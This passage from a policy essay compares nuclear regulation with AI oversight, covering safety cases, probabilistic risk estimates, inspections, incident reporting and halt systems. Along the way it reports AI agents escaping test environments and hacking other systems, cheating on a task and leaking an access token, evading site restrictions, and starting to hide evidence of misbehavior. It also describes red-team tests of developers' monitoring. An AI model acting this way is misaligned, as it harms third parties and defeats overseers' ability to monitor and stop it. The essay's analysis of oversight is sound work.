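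Judge, Nitzberg and Russell accept more of that consequence. They would keep the burden on developers and add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including untested ones, so it would remove the need to extrapolate from tests. But nobody has written a precise specification for "does not help a novice make a biological weapon". Their proposal would give developers a strong reason to look for kinds of AI that can be proved safe, but it would also hold back useful models until developers find them.

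### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can also fail because its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

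AI developers face the same temptation. It is reasonable for Anthropic to use its experience with earlier models as one of four arguments, but this kind of reasoning misled the Nimrod's engineers, and it is weaker when each model is more capable than the last. The company's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That may catch errors, but a model can hardly be an independent judge of an argument about whether models like it are trustworthy.

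Companies are more likely to keep their safety cases honest if a failed case has consequences. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, an internal advisory group may check the company's decisions and a board committee oversees them, so OpenAI still judges its own safety case.

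A license would add the missing consequence, because an outside agency could reject a company's safety argument. Companies would still have an incentive to write what examiners like to read, so the agency would need staff who could run their own tests and look for evidence a company had left out. It would also have to check whether the argument still held after approval, as the company changed the model and people found new uses for it.

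### Premise 3 and the limits of examination

Premise 3 holds for some claims about some models. Examiners can establish with fair confidence that a weak model gives novices little help with a biological weapon, or that a hosted model's filters withstand the attacks experts currently know. They can't yet show that a highly capable model has no dangerous tendencies. METR's argument relies on the models' limited abilities, which is a further problem for licensing because the argument stops holding as models improve, and a license matters most for the strongest models.

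In the rough calculation of a license's value, weak evidence lowers the result in two ways. It lowers d, the share of the covered danger that examiners detect and prevent, because some dangerous models will pass. It also raises D, the burden of the review, because an agency that insists on proof will refuse models that are probably safe. Better tests would raise d and lower D, while a lower standard of proof would reduce D only by letting more dangerous models through.

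An agency could still make useful decisions without requiring a finding that a model is safe. It could require a safety case for each of a few named harms, and approve a model only for hosted use, with the safeguards it had tested, until a set date. The evidence can sometimes support this kind of limited approval, but it can't support permanent approval of published weights for a highly capable model, because the developer would have to prove sub-claim A against every future method of getting more capability out of the model.

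## Putting numbers on the risk

A safety case ends in a judgment that a system is safe enough, but people can disagree about what "enough" means. Nuclear engineers try to narrow the disagreement by estimating how often a reactor will have a serious accident. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they multiply the probabilities of the failures along each path to an accident, then add the results across paths. If an AI agency could do the same, it could set a limit on risk and refuse to license any model that exceeded it.

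### A small event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches as each safety system works or fails. To use round numbers, suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still needs cooling. Diesel generators should start and run the electric pumps. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should take over. Suppose also that each system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it.

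| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Fuel stays cool | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| Fail | Works | Fuel stays cool | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |

Core damage therefore happens by this path once in 100,000 years. In a real PRA, analysts follow thousands of paths from many starting events and add up the frequencies of those that end in seriously damaged fuel. The total is the reactor's core damage frequency.

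The 1-in-100 figures come from fault trees. To build one, analysts start from an unwanted event and trace the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). If the generators fail whenever a starter battery is dead (0.6% of the time) or a fuel pump sticks (0.4%), they fail about 1% of the time. Batteries and pumps break often enough for plant owners to keep good records, and engineers can use those records to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

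The multiplication in the last row is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose 5% of the generator failures come from floods that also disable the steam-driven pump. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and core damage becomes six times as frequent. Buying better generators would barely help, because most of the risk comes from the flood.

### The Reactor Safety Study

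The NRC published the first large analysis of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as for meteorites. It gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

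Critics thought this range was much too narrow. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later. Water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study's ranking of the dangers was therefore better than the one regulators had been using, even though its totals were unreliable.

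### Safety goals and the record of accidents

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that put a number on acceptable risk. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million per year.

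Analysts checking a plant against these goals have to model the containment, the weather and the evacuation as well as the reactor. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a simpler benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

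One accident in 10,000 years sounds remote, but the benchmark applies to each reactor separately:

expected accidents per year = number of reactors × 1/10,000

If all 94 US reactors only just met the benchmark, they would have an accident about every 106 years on average, and the chance of at least one in the next 40 years would be about 31%. At the same rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have an accident about every 23 years.

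The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies two core damage accidents so far. The usual count is three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the benchmark is right, the chance of three or more accidents is about 32%, so the record is compatible with it. But the record is also compatible with any rate from about 0.3 to 4.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, using a 95% confidence interval.

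The count also depends on definitions. Counting each of the three Fukushima meltdowns separately would make the total five. At the benchmark rate, five or more independent accidents would occur only about 5% of the time, but the Fukushima meltdowns weren't independent, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Including early plants such as Fermi 1, where two fuel assemblies melted, would raise the total further. US reactors have had one accident under the usual count in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.5 implied by the benchmark.

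These numbers played little part in the licensing of most US reactors. By the end of the 1970s, regulators had issued construction permits for every US reactor now running except Vogtle 3 and 4. According to the National Academies, the early requirements came from engineering judgment and from deterministic analysis of whether a plant would survive a specified accident, regardless of how likely the accident was. Regulators later used PRA to tighten or relax those requirements, and companies that run existing plants still prefer to use it only for adjustments. In 2023 the NRC's staff were drafting rules for new types of reactor, with one route based on PRA and another that didn't require it.

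Opponents of AI licensing therefore need more than the argument that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. But early nuclear regulators could rely on engineering calculations instead of probabilities, so an AI agency would need risk estimates more than they did.

### Risk thresholds for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold requires extra safety measures once a model can do a particular thing, such as carry out a whole cyberattack unaided.

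AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because abilities are easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but would use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. Without that step, nobody can explain why a company should add safeguards at one level of ability rather than a lower one.

The companies' thresholds contain few numbers, and few of those are probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Magic, an AI startup, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. It also reports that OpenAI once proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later dropped the figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That developer defined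 severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to it. The FRONTIER Act likewise sets limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion without a numerical probability.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to fill the gap by keeping the structure of PRA without requiring exact probabilities. Assessors start from a checklist of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from an ability to a harm, and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, each of which may span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

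Probability bands suit the evidence better than a precise figure like 0.037%, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If a path has three steps and the assessors know each step's probability only to within a factor of ten, their estimate for the whole path could be off by as much as a factor of 1,000.

### Two models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Researchers have made the most progress quantifying AI risk in cybersecurity, where crime was common before AI and at least some statistics exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, it estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

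Two of the nine are ransomware attacks, one on smaller companies and one on large ones, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. For gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their public web software, the estimate without AI is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 0.064 is itself the product of the gang's chances of success at each step it must complete, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights, moving through the network and encrypting the files. This is much like the path to core damage in an event tree, with the victim's defenses as the safety systems.

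The inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten gangs by assuming that 700 criminal groups rent ransomware, then estimating what fractions were the right size, chose victims of this kind, used both theft and encryption, and broke in by this method. They considered 1 to 40 gangs plausible, along with 75 to 500 attempts per gang and roughly $0.35 million to $1.9 million of damage per attack. With the chance of success held at 0.064, the low ends of these ranges give less than $2 million of damage a year and the high ends about $2.4 billion. The estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, so the real uncertainty is narrower than that, but still very wide.

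To estimate what AI adds, the researchers then recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they had approached. They asked how each quantity in this smaller-company model would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular hacking problems. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. This took so much work that for the other eight kinds of attack the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

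AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models. It lowered the estimate in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which pulled down the averages. On the smaller-company ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

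Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and adjust for how the developer releases the model. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence of what AI can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model from before 2026 completed it. Two models released in April 2026 did, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

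They calculate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open public service allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015). The target percentage falls as the estimated cost of cybercrime rises. It would be about 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion, and about 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion.

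The two models rest on expert judgment in different places:

| Input | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Crime statistics and case studies, with assumptions to fill the gaps | An outside estimate of the world total, which the authors divide among types of attacker |
| What AI can do | Scores on two sets of hacking problems | Results of the 32-step attack |
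| How that ability changes real attacks | Nine human experts for one model, simulated experts for eight | The authors' own judgment |
| How well safeguards keep attackers out | Left out, so attackers have full access | The authors' own judgment |

A licensing agency would most need the information in the third row, but neither group had measurements for it. Anterola and colleagues seem to recognize the problem. They propose that extra safeguards should apply as soon as tests show that a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, a rule that would stand even if all their dollar figures were wrong. They judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a number.

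### Where the event tree breaks down for AI

Nuclear engineers don't have a long record of meltdowns either. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't failed in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Demonstrating the core damage benchmark from accident-free operation alone would therefore take 30,000 reactor-years, more than the world has accumulated. PRA instead estimates the rate of core damage from the failure records of parts such as pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates.

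Murray and colleagues divide the attack into parts instead of the model. This is a sensible substitute, but the records are poor. Criminals publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI was involved. They also expect reliable figures on attacks without AI to become harder to find as more attackers use AI, so researchers will lose the baseline for measuring its effect.

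An event tree also needs a complete list of starting events, because the total leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't conceive of all the relevant events in frontier AI. Before July 2026, few analysts would have listed agents getting stuck on impossible test questions as the start of an attack on another company. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends beginning with a limited number of scenarios. That is reasonable for research, but adding up the risks from a few scenarios can't show that a model's total risk is below a legal limit.

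Adversaries cause a different problem, because a safeguard under attack has no fixed failure rate. If an AI model's filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Someone who learns from each refusal will have a better chance. The AI system's own behavior can also change. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

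Shared causes of failure are harder to rule out, too. If OpenAI had estimated a 1 in 100 chance of failure for each of the two barriers its agents crossed in July, multiplying them would have given a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing. Because the barriers shared a weakness, the true figure would have been closer to 1 in 100. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. Some researchers represent these links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each probability depends on others. But experts still have to supply the numbers, and a standard network can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

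Finally, an AI risk estimate soon goes out of date. A plant owner can refine one PRA over decades because the plant changes slowly. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose tests that AI had not mastered, and the best model in their study solved 55% of the problems in one of them, Cybench. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy to be informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurers' tables of past AI losses will also go out of date quickly.

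### Whether rough numbers are better than none

Defenders of these estimates know the numbers are rough. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing a number lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a phrase like "significant risk". Someone who thinks $102 million is too high has to say which input is wrong. Jackson and colleagues think building the model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes gaps in the evidence and the steps where an attack is easiest to stop. The *Reactor Safety Study* supports this view, since it identified important dangers even though its totals were unreliable.

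A rough estimate can also be enough to make a decision. In the earlier illustration, a license averted a quarter of the expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. A $100 million review would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 2,500 ($100 million ÷ $250 billion). If every serious estimate fell between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the agency could go ahead with the review without knowing which was right. But if the estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the agency couldn't tell from this calculation whether the review was worthwhile.

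This arithmetic fails altogether when the harm has no limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Any review would then be worth its cost, and so would a ban. An agency would have to use another method for such harms, or put a finite value on them and defend it.

The main objection to the numbers is false precision. A target of 1.5% looks like a measurement, although it rests largely on judgment, and an official who sees it in a summary may not read the caveats. The meteorite comparison misled people in this way in 1975. The danger is greater when a company's license depends on the result. An applicant could use only values that Murray and colleagues consider plausible and still estimate ransomware damage at less than a thousandth of a pessimist's figure. An agency with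 a numerical limit would have to choose the important assumptions itself, and its choices would largely decide who got a license.

Nuclear engineers have a partial remedy for missing data. New types of reactor have little operating history, and Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, judge classical PRA inadequate for them. They suggest starting from worst-case assumptions, using probabilities where the evidence allows, and assuming that some parts without data will fail. An AI agency could likewise give a safeguard no credit until the developer had shown how often it fails under attack. Developers would then have a reason to collect the missing data, and nobody would have to invent a probability for an untested filter. However, Joslin and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case assumptions can make the estimated harm from a reactor too large to be useful.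 For a highly capable AI model, such assumptions might rule out every release.

Rough risk estimates are more useful for comparing options than for setting a pass-fail threshold. An agency could reasonably conclude that publishing a model's weights adds more risk than hosting the model with filters, because many of the uncertain inputs are the same for both and partly cancel out. The estimates are too rough to justify refusing one model at 1.2 in 10,000 and approving another at 0.8 in 10,000.

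## Inspection, incident reports and the power to shut down

A reactor that was safe when it was licensed can become dangerous years later if its owner neglects it. The NRC therefore keeps inspectors at every operating plant, requires prompt reports of serious problems and can order an owner to shut a reactor down. An AI agency could have the same powers whether or not it also issued licenses.

### Inspectors at the plant

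The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shifted the NRC's attention from licensing new reactors to watching the ones already running. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the agency then stationed two resident inspectors at every plant. NRC rules require the owner to give them office space and immediate access to the plant, and forbid the owner's staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. Residents tour the equipment, watch tests and read the plant's internal reports of faults. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

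At first, inspections depended heavily on the individual inspector. Social scientists whom the NRC hired in 1982 found that its staff assessed plants subjectively and without adequate training. In a 1994 study funded by several utilities, which had an interest in the result, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. In 1997 congressional auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. A year later a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it focused on risk and results.

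### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC responded with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it adopted in 2000 after trials at eight reactors. Plant owners report performance indicators every quarter. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. This indicator is green for up to three shutdowns, white above three, yellow above six and red above 25.

Inspectors' findings get the same colors. For a problem with reactor equipment, analysts use PRA to estimate how much it raised the core damage frequency, and the NRC responds more strongly to larger increases.

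| Color | Added core damage frequency per year | Usual NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspection continues and the owner fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A wider inspection of the causes and of related weaknesses |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team inspection, and possibly orders |

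The small event tree described earlier shows how this works. The plant loses grid power once every ten years, and its generators fail once in 100 attempts. If the steam-driven pump is broken, any generator failure during a power loss leads to core damage, so the frequency rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 per year while the pump is out. A pump that has been broken for one day adds

0.00099 × 1/365 ≈ 2.7 in 1,000,000

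which is a white finding. Ten days would make it yellow, and 40 days red.

Both the industry and a prominent critic of its safety record praised the new system, according to Longstreth and colleagues. President Trump nevertheless ordered the NRC in May 2025 to make the system less burdensome.

An AI agency could copy the escalating response more easily than the grading, because nobody has a trustworthy probabilistic risk assessment for a frontier model. The agency could instead grade an incident by how many independent safeguards were still working. Useful indicators might include the share of AI agents' activity that the company monitors, how long alerts wait before a person reviews them, and how often the system for stopping a job fails in drills. Companies would learn to make these numbers look good, though, and a company with good numbers could still have a serious problem.

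### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, while FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was shut down for refueling, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel's lid found a hole beside it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, meant to resist corrosion, still held back the water, which is under high pressure when the reactor runs. The NRC later calculated that this and other defects had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over the previous year, 60 times its benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

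There had been plenty of signs. Staff had photographed rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000, and filters in the containment building clogged so often that workers had to change them every couple of days. NRC inspectors knew about some of these signs but didn't recognize what they meant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so had inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The company had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its past inspections of the lid.

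The NRC nearly caught the problem anyway. After other plants found dangerous cracks in their nozzles in 2001, it wanted the most vulnerable reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let the plant run until February 16, 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded later that year that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC was in effect requiring proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety.

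Once a plant is running, the burden of proof can shift to the regulator, whatever the law says. An AI agency would probably face more of this pressure, because stopping a widely used model would disrupt many businesses and hospitals. They would complain immediately, while people might disagree about the danger.

### How soon a company must report

A nuclear plant must report some events, such as serious damage to a safety barrier, within hours, even if nobody is hurt. State AI laws allow more time.

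| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Declared emergency | 1 hour |
| NRC | Serious damage to a main safety barrier | 8 hours |
| NRC | Written analysis of the event | 60 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

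The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or the start of a catastrophe. A broader one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face does not meet these conditions. A rule like the NRC's would make a failed barrier reportable by itself.

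A reporting deadline also starts to run only when the company discovers the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June 2026, and that the authorities were not told until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Three months is a long time for a site's owner to be unaware of a security flaw, and a legal deadline would shorten that delay only if the developer was monitoring its agents well enough to notice the incident.

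Reports are also useful to other companies. Cracks at other plants prompted the NRC to ask about Davis-Besse. OpenAI has begun publishing reports on its agents' misbehavior, including a case in which a model publicly posted a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. A regulator could require every developer to share such findings, even when they are embarrassing.

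### Reviewers inside AI companies

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), a former senior Commerce Department official under President Biden, proposes that Congress immediately require embedded independent reviewers and government safety review while a commission works out the rest. She doesn't specify what the reviewers could see, publish or order, so it's unclear whether they would resemble resident inspectors.

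METR has come closest to the role so far. In early 2026 it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is close to the number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

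METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's document mattered because it showed that the company's public statement, though defensible, was more reassuring than its own analysis. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied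 a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose which important evidence it could not discuss, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions because they can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

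The NRC also keeps trade secrets and security details from the public, but its officials see the evidence first, decide what to withhold and can act on what they have read. With METR, the company controls what becomes public, and nobody who has seen everything can order a change. A government inspector with full access could order changes even if the public still saw a redacted report.

Some of METR's shorter projects look even more like nuclear inspections. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week attempt by one staff member to defeat parts of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both found new vulnerabilities. An inspector can test whether monitoring works without having to decide whether a model is safe. AI adds one difficulty. The boric acid at Davis-Besse left visible rust, but METR warned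 in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehavior.

### Stopping a reactor and stopping a model

A reactor's license includes technical specifications that set out when the operator must shut it down, so most shutdowns don't require an order. If both emergency generators are out of service, for example, a typical plant has two hours to restore one before it must start shutting down. The NRC can also order an immediate shutdown. In March 1979 it closed five plants because the computer program used to check whether their pipes could withstand earthquakes contained an error. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

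OpenAI itself decided to pause some training and hold back a model in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

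After a research model in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. TechSpot reports that a person acknowledged the monitoring system's alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, so the job kept running for hours until someone stopped it by hand.

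OpenAI has since built a central halt system called Control Room. Its *Safety* page describes the system, announced in November, as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". According to 日本時事新聞, a research job's output now stops within 35 seconds of an order, and a job halts automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The September alert came within 15 minutes, so with a working 35-second halt the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem.

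The automatic stop works much like a technical specification, which is one of the easiest parts of nuclear regulation to copy. A license could require a developer to stop its agents whenever monitoring fails, and an inspector could order surprise drills. At present OpenAI decides when to stop, what counts as fixed and when to restart, and a rival that had the same accident could keep running its agents.

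### Enforcement without a license in the EU

The European Union has strong powers over general-purpose AI models even though it does not license them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

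The European Commission may soon use its powers under the AI Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

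The lawyers have a serious argument. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion seems to cover the research model behind most of the July attack, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks arising from development as well as use. The Commission's case still looks stronger for Sol than for the research model. If the lawyers are right about the research model, Europe's powerful tools don't apply at the stage where the harm began.

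### Supervision compared with prior approval

Continuing oversight transfers to AI better than prior approval does, mainly because inspectors can ask narrower questions. They can check whether a halt system works, or whether a company's private risk estimate matches its public one, without predicting how the model will behave in untested situations. They can also follow a model through its updates and see how the company uses it internally. AI inspectors would have better records than nuclear inspectors do, because a developer can log everything its agents write. They would need AI to help read the logs.

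The main weakness of nuclear-style inspection for AI is that it is too slow. Corrosion took years to damage the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and the NRC still missed it. AI agents can attack a company within hours, so an inspector may arrive only in time to investigate. The agency may also hesitate to stop a model once customers depend on it, as the NRC hesitated to shut down Davis-Besse in 2001.

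Requiring a few narrow approvals would help with both weaknesses. Nuclear engineers bring a new reactor to full power in stages and check the results at each stage before going further. A developer could likewise need an inspector's agreement before giving a model internet access or letting its staff use it widely. The inspector would confirm that the monitoring and halt systems worked, without certifying the model as safe. A delay at that point would slow the company down but wouldn't cut off any customers.

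These powers stop working once a developer has published a model's weights. The people running the copies would have no duty to report accidents, and neither a halt order nor a European market ban would stop copies already on private computers. Reports from victims and cloud companies could still help others defend themselves. The last effective inspection of an open-weight model is the one before publication, so the agency has to judge then whether the model is safe, a decision that supervision would otherwise let it put off.

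## Industry self-policing and the liability behind it

American reactor operators fund their own inspectors in addition to the NRC's. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to examine and grade one another's plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Leading AI companies now want to police themselves too, and the White House prefers that to new legislation.

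### How operators came to inspect one another

About 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant. The shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented damage, according to Devanney, an engineer and fierce critic of the NRC. But nobody told the rest of the industry, so the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know they only had to shut off the leaking valve.

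Utilities set up INPO within months of the accident. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO for seven years, gives much of the credit to Bill Lee, the head of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that every utility had to join (*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, 2015). Membership is still legally voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. In a traditional review, a team that includes engineers from other plants spends about two weeks on site, watching control-room crews and maintenance work. These engineers have done the same jobs and know where people cut corners. The team also looks at how the head office manages the plant, which the NRC doesn't usually do. When the team finds a weakness,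 it writes up the problem and its causes, and later checks that the plant has fixed it. INPO now collects operating data from every plant between visits and sends reports of accidents and near misses to all of them.

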